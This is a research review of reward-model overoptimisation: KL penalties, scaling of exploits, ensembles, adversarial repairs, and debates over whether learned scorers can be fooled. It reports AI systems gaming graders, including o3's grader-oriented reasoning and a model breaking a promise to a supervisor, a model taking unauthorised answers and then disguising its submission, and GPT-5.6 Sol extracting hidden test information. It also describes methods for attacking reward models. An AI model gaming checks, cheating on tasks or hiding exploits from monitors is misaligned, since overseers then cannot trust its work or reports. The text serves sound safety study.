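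They also trained language models with each penalty and, like Gao and colleagues, measured quality with a larger reward model. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs, and using either one mattered far more than the choice between them. This may still be consistent with Gao and colleagues' result, since stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have done as well. In both cases the researchers chose the penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which developers usually can't do.

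Over many steps, a policy can stay close to the starting policy in each decision and still reach very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the starting policy eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising differences in the situations a policy reaches, not only in its choices. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, but they would differ for an AI system that uses tools or holds a long conversation.

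### Training without a penalty

In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described the KL penalty as standard in all leading language models. Since then, many researchers who train models to reason have dropped it. DAPO, a 2025 training method, left it out, according to *BFS-PO* (2026), and several later projects did the same. This evidence comes from individual papers, few of them from the largest developers, so it doesn't show what share of training runs now omit the penalty.

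Some training runs now omit the KL penalty, mainly because their reward no longer comes from a learned model. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) treats the penalty as critical for training against a learned reward model but unnecessary when a program can check the answers.

Some researchers also want the policy to move further. The model in *Learning When to Think* (2026) had to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. Its starting policy rarely did either, so a KL penalty would have discouraged both. Others drop the penalty for practical reasons, since calculating it requires running the starting policy alongside the new one. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the two models didn't fit in the memory of the two available processors.

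Dropping the KL penalty can improve results slightly. *AGPO* (2026) compared coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. First-attempt accuracy was highest with no penalty in all five tests, beating the strongest penalty by 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points. But performance without a penalty declined noticeably when training continued for hundreds of steps.

Not all recent work has dropped the KL penalty. *iGRPO* (2026), another method for training reasoning, keeps a penalty on every token. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a standard algorithm collapse when rewards came only at the end of a task. That penalty, however, kept the policy close to its own recent version rather than to a starting policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the penalty as part of the normal method for training against a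 learned reward model.

The argument for dropping the KL penalty is weakest when an AI judge checks the outputs, because the judge is a learned scorer that a policy can fool. Without the penalty, how far the policy moves depends on what it samples, how large each update is and when the developers stop training.

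## Do more capable policies find stranger exploits?

Claim (e) is that more optimisation power makes things worse. Overoptimisation curves support this only for a single policy that is pushed harder. The claim also covers more capable policies, which might find exploits that weaker ones missed in the same scorer, as the AI does in Yudkowsky's story.

### A larger policy against the same reward model

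Gao and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale by optimising two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The policies were 100 and 500 times the size of the reward model, which is the kind of mismatch the story requires.

The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not appear to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may be better at imitating the human-written examples it learned from, which would improve its starting point without making it a stronger optimiser.

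Testing two policy sizes can't reveal a threshold above both. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their policies to actively manipulate the scorer, because the models weren't powerful enough. They warned that their fitted laws might break down for models that could.

### Abrupt shifts in simpler agents

Earlier the same year, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had reported a less comforting pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards by hand and compared each with a true reward that they didn't use in training. They mainly varied the agent's size, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation. In some simulations they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its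 observations.

With five of the nine flawed rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, behaviour changed abruptly once agents reached a particular size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the flawed one favoured a high average speed. Smaller agents let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the main road flowed freely, even though the stopped cars made no progress.

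Every agent had the same flawed reward, but only the larger ones found this exploit, as claim (e) predicts. An onlooker would immediately reject the result, though it's easy to see why it scores well. However, the rewards were short formulas, not learned models, and the agents didn't start from a language model that already imitated people. Greater capability also didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, larger agents rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and scored more points in the game.

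### Comparisons from 2026

The closest evidence on learned scorers comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who repeated their medical training run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters and the less accurate AI judge. That judge gave the larger policies scores similar to those of the original 7-billion-parameter policy, but three leading models used to check the judge scored the larger policies higher. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share that all three checkers rejected grew at a comparable rate for every policy size. The checkers' scores peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy, step 200 for the 14-billion one and step 400 for the 32-billion one, so larger policies didn't consistently peak earlier.

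Two other papers found less exploitation in more capable models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation fell as models grew, but a 32-billion-parameter model with clean data and an improved reward still had an exploitation rate of 11.9%. *SpecBench* (2026), which scored coding agents with test programs rather than learned scorers, compared their results on tests they could use with their results on hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the tests they could use, but weaker agents did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrank with capability but never reached zero. This gap is an imperfect measure of exploitation, since a weak agent may fail hidden tests because it writes poor programs.

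*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that, in a coding environment, visible exploits appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept. On the paper's scale, exploitation rose from 0.48 at 7 billion parameters to 0.65 at 14 billion.

These results may be compatible. A model has to understand its scorer to exploit it deliberately, but it has less to gain from cheating on tasks it can do honestly. On any given set of tasks, exploitation could therefore rise with capability and then fall. It could rise again when developers move to harder tasks. Nobody has tested this across a wide enough range of models.

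*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of size from differences between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks. It cites a narrower comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of tool use, the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The increase is probably due to the extra training rather than a difference in size.

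Developers' general impressions, though not measurements, also suggest that the problem grows with training and capability. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes agents finding exploits that were more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing such exploits becomes harder as models advance.

### How reasoning could defeat rarity

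How likely a policy is to find an exploit during training depends partly on how often the starting policy produces it by chance. A policy that reasons in writing before it answers can also find one through that reasoning.

A policy might write a particular exploit by chance only once in 10^20 responses. If 1% of its responses include reasoning about how the answer will be scored, and 5% of those end with the exploit (both percentages are invented), the exploit appears once in 2,000 responses. The KL divergence needed to make it the policy's standard answer then falls from 46 nats to 7.6.

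If the exploit appears once in 2,000 responses, each step has 256 responses, and the judge accepts the exploit 90% of the time, the exploit would be rewarded only 0.12 times per step. That is far below the rates at which exploits took hold in the planted-exploit experiments. But if training raised the share of responses that consider the scoring from 1% to 50%, this would rise to 5.8 times per step.

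Training on ordinary tasks could cause that increase even without the exploit, because thinking about what a grader will check can help a policy earn rewards honestly, for example by reminding it to follow the required format. The strengthened habit could then make the exploit common. A developer who had sampled the starting policy to estimate its propensities might have seen neither the habit nor the exploit.

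This route leads only to exploits the policy can think of. A policy can guess that a judge likes thorough answers, but it would struggle to deduce which mixture of programming terms and foreign words makes a particular reward model give a score above 40. To find that out, it would need many rewards to learn from, or access to the scorer.

### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. An automated monitor read the model's written reasoning and flagged responses that considered scoring or oversight that lay outside the scenario. Such responses became more common as training progressed, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. The rise also occurred in a test where the reasoning stayed roughly the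 same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

The table shows how often the monitor flagged such reasoning in three of the alignment tests, late in this training and in the released model.

| Test | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Recording values that break a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Answering questions when a high score has unwelcome consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

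A fall in the rate is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. The high rates are also specific to the tests. In samples of real use across various models, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

The model mostly speculated about hidden tests, monitors and reviewers rather than a learned reward model, although in one case it guessed that a language model would judge how believable its answer was. Successful exploits remained very rare in training throughout this period, so a model can reason about a grader without exploiting it. A model's guesses about what the grader rewards are also sometimes wrong.

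Written reasoning also doesn't prove that beliefs about a grader cause a model's behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by changing those beliefs. They fine-tuned copies of o3 checkpoints on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another's said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

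A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers ran similar tests on trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the model sided more often with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

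This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to graders in particular. But the grader in the documents was an automated code scorer, not a reward model trained on human preferences, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. A related post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a similar trend, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions.

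A sceptic in the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes this interpretation, arguing that Anthropic's Opus acts as if obeying an "overpowering urge", not as if trying to satisfy a user or fool a judge. One of the o3 researchers replied by pointing to the experiment with invented documents. That experiment counts against a fixed urge in o3, since a fixed urge wouldn't reverse when the model's beliefs did, but it doesn't settle the question for Opus.

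Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though this appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

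For the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports significant rates of such reasoning. Awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward. The representation evidently helped the model earn reward, though that could include reward earned honestly.

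### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

Exploits can also distort measurements of a finished model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR counted an attempt as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In some attempts, the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

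| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The scorers were hidden tests and task rules, not a learned reward model, and METR was measuring the model, not training it. The case therefore provides little evidence about a reward model's optima. It does show that a highly capable model may still cheat often, though the smaller gaps in *SpecBench* might suggest otherwise. METR cautions that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate of cheating.

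### Stranger exploits or more human-looking ones?

One of two reasonable expectations about future policies is that more capable ones will find stranger optima because they search further. They can try more approaches, complete longer sequences of steps and sometimes inspect the scorer directly. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 shows that at least two reward models give high scores to strange outputs.

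The other expectation is that capable policies will exploit scorers in more human-looking ways because they can predict what graders will score highly. Such a model would write a confident, complete and well-organised wrong answer rather than a string of symbols. It might also anticipate suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to correct answers and then tried to make its submission look less suspicious.

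Most of the recent cases fit the second expectation. Looking for the answers and telling a reviewer what they want to hear are familiar forms of human cheating. But these cases come largely from coding tasks and staged scenarios that offer opportunities for this kind of cheating. Monitors also look for behaviour that researchers already recognise as cheating, so they may miss stranger exploits. METR adds that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign if models have just learned to escape detection.

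To test which of the two expectations is right, researchers could train policies of several sizes against the same learned reward model, with and without written reasoning. They would compare the policies at equal proxy scores, so that a larger policy wouldn't look worse just because it had optimised harder. People who didn't know which policy wrote each response would identify the responses that the reward model had overrated, and say which of these they would reject at a glance. The share rejected at a glance should rise with policy size if more capable policies search their way to stranger optima, and fall if they rely on a model of what graders like, because more of their bad responses would need careful checking.

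Researchers could also test each policy's exploits on other scorers, including people. An exploit based on a general idea of what graders like should often work on a scorer the policy was not trained against, whereas one that depends on a quirk of a single network should usually fail. Separately trained networks can have some of the same quirks if they share training data, which would make their results harder to interpret, so human graders would be the most informative.

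## Can better reward models remove the bad optima?

Hibbard expected a good enough recogniser to be impossible to fool. So far, larger reward models and retrained AI judges have proved harder to fool, but not impossible.

"Good enough" could mean that the reward model has no bad optima at all, so that no search can find a worthless response that outscores good ones, or only that it has none that a particular policy reaches in a particular training run. Under Yudkowsky's argument, a reward model must meet the stricter standard. Developers can manage with the looser one, but must meet it again whenever they change the policy or train for longer.

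### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that scores too high on one may not do so on the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested this by repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models, which were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

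They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a response 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 7. The average is 3, so this response beats one that all five models score at 2.5. It loses under the other two rules, because its lowest score is 2 and its average minus half the variance is 1.

With best-of-n sampling up to *n* = 12,500, neither of these cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when some labels were wrong. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 30% when all labels were correct and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong.

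In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

### Errors that all the members share

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. The team trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each one was trained on. They made five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. Yet when two reward models from different language models scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half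 the time.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were built on different language models than when they shared one. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit summaries, the summaries chosen by the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared one language model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built on five different language models raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Reinforcement learning showed more overoptimisation when a separate language model judged the outputs than when this reward model did.

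Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for exploits that the more diverse ensembles had failed to stop. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

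Every model in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a cautious rule that penalises disagreement had little to penalise. The researchers suggest that the models in an ensemble tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a response is far from any training example.

The surviving exploits were all mundane. An ensemble might do better against alien exploits if these depend on quirks of one network. But an optimiser rewarded by the whole ensemble would search for gibberish that every member scores highly. Neither team searched for such gibberish.

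### What more judges add

Developers have since reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their parameters, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one model. Both approaches can reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the starting policy's responses. It uses this result to explain why averaging reward models helps. But responses that the starting policy almost never gives have little effect on that measure of closeness.

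Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much an extra judge adds. If *J* judges have equally large errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is as accurate as that of

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

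They also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives list-style answers two extra points, lists may really be two points better, or every judge may be overrating them by two points. The scores are identical in both cases, so someone has to check quality in another way. This is a serious problem for a version of Hibbard's proposal in which machines improve by agreeing with each other, though not for one in which they keep consulting people.

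In a further test, Afrin and Shihab used up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics questions. Choosing by the average score of all five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, while a perfect judge would have managed 37%. Across all possible panels, five judges beat a single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was clearly better than the plain average.

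Language-model judges have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems using the combined verdicts of several evaluators. Accuracy improved at first but later fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with one evaluator. The policy had found templates for wrong solutions that most of the evaluators approved.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

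Instead of hoping that reward models disagree about bad responses, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find responses on which they do. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a target reward model and a second one as a check. The attacking policy starts as an ordinary language model and earns

*R*₁ − λ*R*₂

where *R*₁ is the target's score, *R*₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. It earns this only if *R*₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward that rises with *R*₁, which pushes it back above the threshold.

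With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −3 on the second model gets a reward of 31. One that scores 3 and 2 gets −17, despite its higher target score. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score very low on the second model and slightly above average on the target. In a simulated test, the attack succeeded 93% of the time by a strict standard, but only 16% of the time with equal weights on the two scores, and never without the threshold.

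The researchers attacked three leading reward models of the time. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one but human annotators preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, the researchers also trained a policy against each target alone, for three times the training length that gave the best results.

| Target | Adv-RM, judged by people | Ordinary overoptimisation, judged by people | What the attack exploited |
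|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 18% | Leaving out punctuation |

These are good examples of claim (a), that some inputs score highly although people would reject them, in some cases at a glance. They are weaker evidence for claim (d), that real optimisation reaches such inputs, because the attacker was rewarded for finding answers that the second reward model scored low. In the simulated test, policies trained against the target alone often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

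To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 successful attacks with better-than-average responses from the starting policy. They marked the starting policy's responses as preferred, without any human labelling, and retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new comparisons. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the same kind of attack no longer worked.

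In tests on reward models with 8 billion parameters, policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones, and training was more stable than with ensembles. The policies' peak quality in the simulated test rose only a little, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

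The method depends on the second reward model not sharing the target's errors. If both overrate a response, the attacker isn't rewarded for writing it, so the repair leaves that error in place. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also found that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

### Using the reward model to find its own failures

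*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) looks for wrongly scored responses without using the second reward model. To find bad responses that score too highly, it starts with a language model trained to prefer what people rejected. At each step, this model proposes its most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of them added, and the method picks a token that is both likely and high-scoring. This should produce a fluent bad response that the reward model scores highly. The method reverses this procedure to find good responses that score too low.

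They apply this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model classifies most confidently, keep the variants it gets wrong, and add them to the training data with corrected labels. For one set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, this increased the number of training pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% for that set, and from 68.8% to 67.0% for a second set. With 512 test pairs in each set, differences of this size could be due to chance.

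The new reward models did better, on average, with responses that Pathmanathan and Huang had padded, repeated or misspelled, but slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. The researchers do not claim their reward models are robust in general, and they note that finding every failure may be infeasible.

The reward model can guide this search without identifying which responses are bad, because that information comes from the language model that proposed the words. If that model writes a good answer, the procedure will label it as bad. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the failures instead.

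### Repairs tested on readable text

Neither repair was tested on text like the optimised gibberish that outscored GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues point out that Adv-RM's attacker could write only natural language. Pathmanathan and Huang's method avoids gibberish even more strictly, because it considers only likely tokens. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attack had stopped working, but there may still be bad optima that a different kind of search would find.

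Repairs against one kind of attack often do little against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on reward models and search engines in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Most of their attacks on reward models edit a response that people rejected until it outscores the one people preferred. The edits include typing errors, plausible word substitutions and token swaps guided by the model's gradients. Another attack inserts unrelated sentences. During training, the researchers penalised the reward model whenever an edited response scored higher than the original.

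Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave better protection than any one kind, sometimes even against the attack that the single method was designed for. It also reduced the exploitation of reward models in reinforcement learning. Gradient-guided swaps can turn a response into nonsense, so these experiments come closer than the other two to testing whether a repair works on gibberish. However, the attacks change a written response bit by bit, whereas Zhang and colleagues' search never had to pass through sensible text. Tamber and colleagues also warn that a model can look more robust than it is if the search is too short. Their search tried 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps.

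A developer can also leave the reward model's errors in place and try to detect when a policy is exploiting them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on one type of task helped suppress exploits on others. But the detector is also a learned classifier, so a policy might eventually learn to evade it.

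### Asking people again during training

The repair closest to Hibbard's 2004 design is to collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. As the policy changes, responses that were off-distribution become part of the training data. The policy's outputs show which of the reward model's errors it is reaching, so nobody has to search the whole space of possible texts to find them.

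How many labels this takes depends on the timing. Suppose a share *s* of the policy's responses contains an exploit, and people compare random pairs of responses. A pair shows that the exploit is bad only if exactly one response contains it, which happens with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*). At 1%, it would take about 50,000 comparisons to get 1,000 useful pairs, the number of attacks that Bukharin and colleagues added. At 50%, it would take 2,000. At 99%, it would take about 50,000 again, because both responses in nearly every pair contain the exploit and a rater can only say which is less bad. Pairing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's avoids this last problem.

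Developers also have to keep collecting labels. After a single round, the policy may only move to another exploit, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiment when they blocked one. Developers need to keep the old comparisons in the training data too, or the reward model may stop rejecting earlier exploits.

Fresh labels work only if raters can tell that a response is bad. Raters would immediately reject gibberish, a lone colon or an answer without punctuation, so fresh labels work well against alien exploits like these. They are a poor remedy for persuasive wrong answers, because if raters prefer long medical answers with errors they can't spot, new comparisons will train the reward model to score those answers even higher. People who see one response at a time may also miss habits that look strange only across many responses, such as overusing lists or repeatedly mentioning goblins or wedding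 parties.

Bukharin and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others with the idea of searching for responses on which reward models and people disagree. The 2016 paper did not implement the idea, and Bukharin and colleagues consider it too expensive and difficult to rely on human labelling for this.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes a way to penalise strange exploits as they appear, without human raters. While a policy learns to play chords along with live music, a second network is continually trained to distinguish the policy's output from real examples. The policy earns extra reward for output that this network classifies as real. Because the extra reward measures resemblance to existing music, the method may also penalise an unusual accompaniment that listeners would enjoy. The reward also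 changes as the second network learns, which makes training less stable.

### The record with image classifiers

Researchers have trained image classifiers against attacks for more than a decade. They search for the small change to a training image that most increases the classifier's error, then train the classifier on the altered image with its original label. Tamber and colleagues describe two standard methods: a 2015 method that takes a single step in the direction given by the gradients, and a 2018 method that can take several.

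These methods make classifiers harder to fool, but mainly with the kinds of change used in training. Networks trained on single-step changes were often still easy to fool with changes made in several steps. Nguyen and colleagues could still find images that fooled digit classifiers after retraining, using a search that had no limit on how far an image could change. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to build a reward model with no bad optima.

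Text makes that goal harder in one respect. A photograph of a cat with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph of a cat, so researchers can automatically give the altered image the same label. But changing one word of an answer can make it wrong, so they can't assume that small edits leave its quality unchanged.

Preventing a policy from reaching bad optima is easier than removing them, because the developer controls the optimiser. Someone who attacks a finished image classifier can study it indefinitely, and its developers may never see the attack. In reinforcement learning, developers see the policy's outputs and can correct the reward model before they continue. After training, the reward model's remaining errors no longer matter unless someone uses it again. Developers who use best-of-n sampling in a released product lose part of this advantage, because the reward model still chooses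 responses to prompts nobody has checked.

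## Do realistic AI-generated faces count against the smiley-face case?

Image generators learn from photographs to draw human faces, without anyone defining a face for them. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) used this success to question whether an AI that learned human values would get them as badly wrong as Yudkowsky expected.

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If an AI's values left out a single component, such as people's dislike of boredom, a future optimised for all the others might be nearly worthless. Grace replied that we could call faces fragile for the same reason, because a face without a nose doesn't look normal. But generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Her examples came from a website that shows computer-generated faces, and almost all of them looked like real people.

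Yudkowsky feared that a machine would learn a boundary far from the human one. Realistic AI-generated faces suggest that networks have an inductive bias that tends to lead them to boundaries close to ours, even for something as complicated as a face. Grace also argued that small differences between an AI's values and ours might not be catastrophic.

### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered on Twitter that people should wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He accepted that an AI can learn what a face is, but objected that the image a network rates as most face-like doesn't look much like a human face.

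Other researchers disagreed about what that request means. The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of networks trained together. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is a real photograph or was made by the generator.

One critic of Soares took "most face-like" to mean the image that a generator makes from its most probable input. The critic tried this with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN whose most probable input is all zeros, and got an ordinary human face. Another commenter pointed out that the most probable input doesn't necessarily give the most probable image, since many inputs might lead to nearly the same picture.

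A defender of Soares thought that probability was the wrong measure. The essay that a language model rates most probable is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length, but someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality. The equivalent for faces is the image that the discriminator scores highest. Another commenter predicted, without testing it, that this image would look at least as inhuman as the distorted pictures people had already made by optimising images against classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images make the prediction plausible, though the researchers evolved them against a classifier of everyday objects, not a discriminator.

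### Does anyone optimise a scorer that way?

Several people replied that nobody uses a discriminator like this. If engineers trained a system to plan a factory the way others train GANs to draw faces, its mistakes should resemble a face generator's, which are mostly small. It wouldn't matter that someone could search the discriminator for absurd outputs with high scores if nobody did so. Another commenter added that Grace's claim was about what models learn, not about whether they withstand adversarial search. A model of faces can include everything important and still give absurd images high scores, and it isn't obvious that a safe AI needs a scorer without this weakness.

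This is a fair defence of Grace's argument, but developers of language models do optimise against learned scorers, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. The commenter who predicted inhuman faces made a similar point about actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, learns to estimate how good they are. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving, but the actor can keep finding actions that the critic overrates.

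GAN training also optimises against a learned scorer, because the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. It produces good faces partly because the discriminator keeps learning too. Whenever the discriminator wrongly rates a generated image as real, further training on generated images and a large stock of real photographs teaches it to reject similar ones. This is closer to Hibbard's continual relearning than to training against a fixed reward model. The same commenter predicted that the images would turn strange if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator.

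The faces are therefore evidence that optimising against a learned scorer can work well if the scorer is updated as the optimiser improves. How far this applies to human values depends on whether anyone can supply training examples equivalent to the real photographs.

Ronny Fernandez, who considered the argument about values the best part of Grace's post, came to doubt it in a recorded conversation with Ege Erdil, a critic of the post. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a human face, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan will have good results, or whether a situation that looks good really is. If the task is to keep a diamond in a room, for example, some failures look exactly like success to the person checking. A scorer trained on such judgements could learn to favour outcomes that only look good. Another commenter noted that people sometimes misjudge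 faces too, but agreed that they judge faces much better than whole worlds.

Erdil also thought that the stakes mattered. He guessed that one or two in a million faces from the website would look very unrealistic. A bad face does no harm, and the developers can learn from it. But a system with a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic error in each decision would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions. A low average error rate is enough for drawing faces but may not be enough for a system that can do irreversible harm.

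### When small errors are harmless

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, granted that some small differences in values are harmless. Let *U*(*s*) be the true value of an outcome *s* and *U*′(*s*) the value that the AI has learned to give it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the outcome. If the AI chooses the outcome *a* that it values most, and *b* is the outcome that is truly best, then

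*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*′(*a*) − ε ≥ *U*′(*b*) − ε ≥ *U*(*b*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI values *a* at least as highly as *b*. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best possible one, however hard it optimises.

The guarantee requires the error to be small for every outcome the AI could choose. Jenner and Treutlein are more worried about learned values that are nearly perfect in simple cases, such as situations people easily understand, and badly wrong elsewhere. Realistic faces are one of the simple cases, so they provide little evidence against this possibility.

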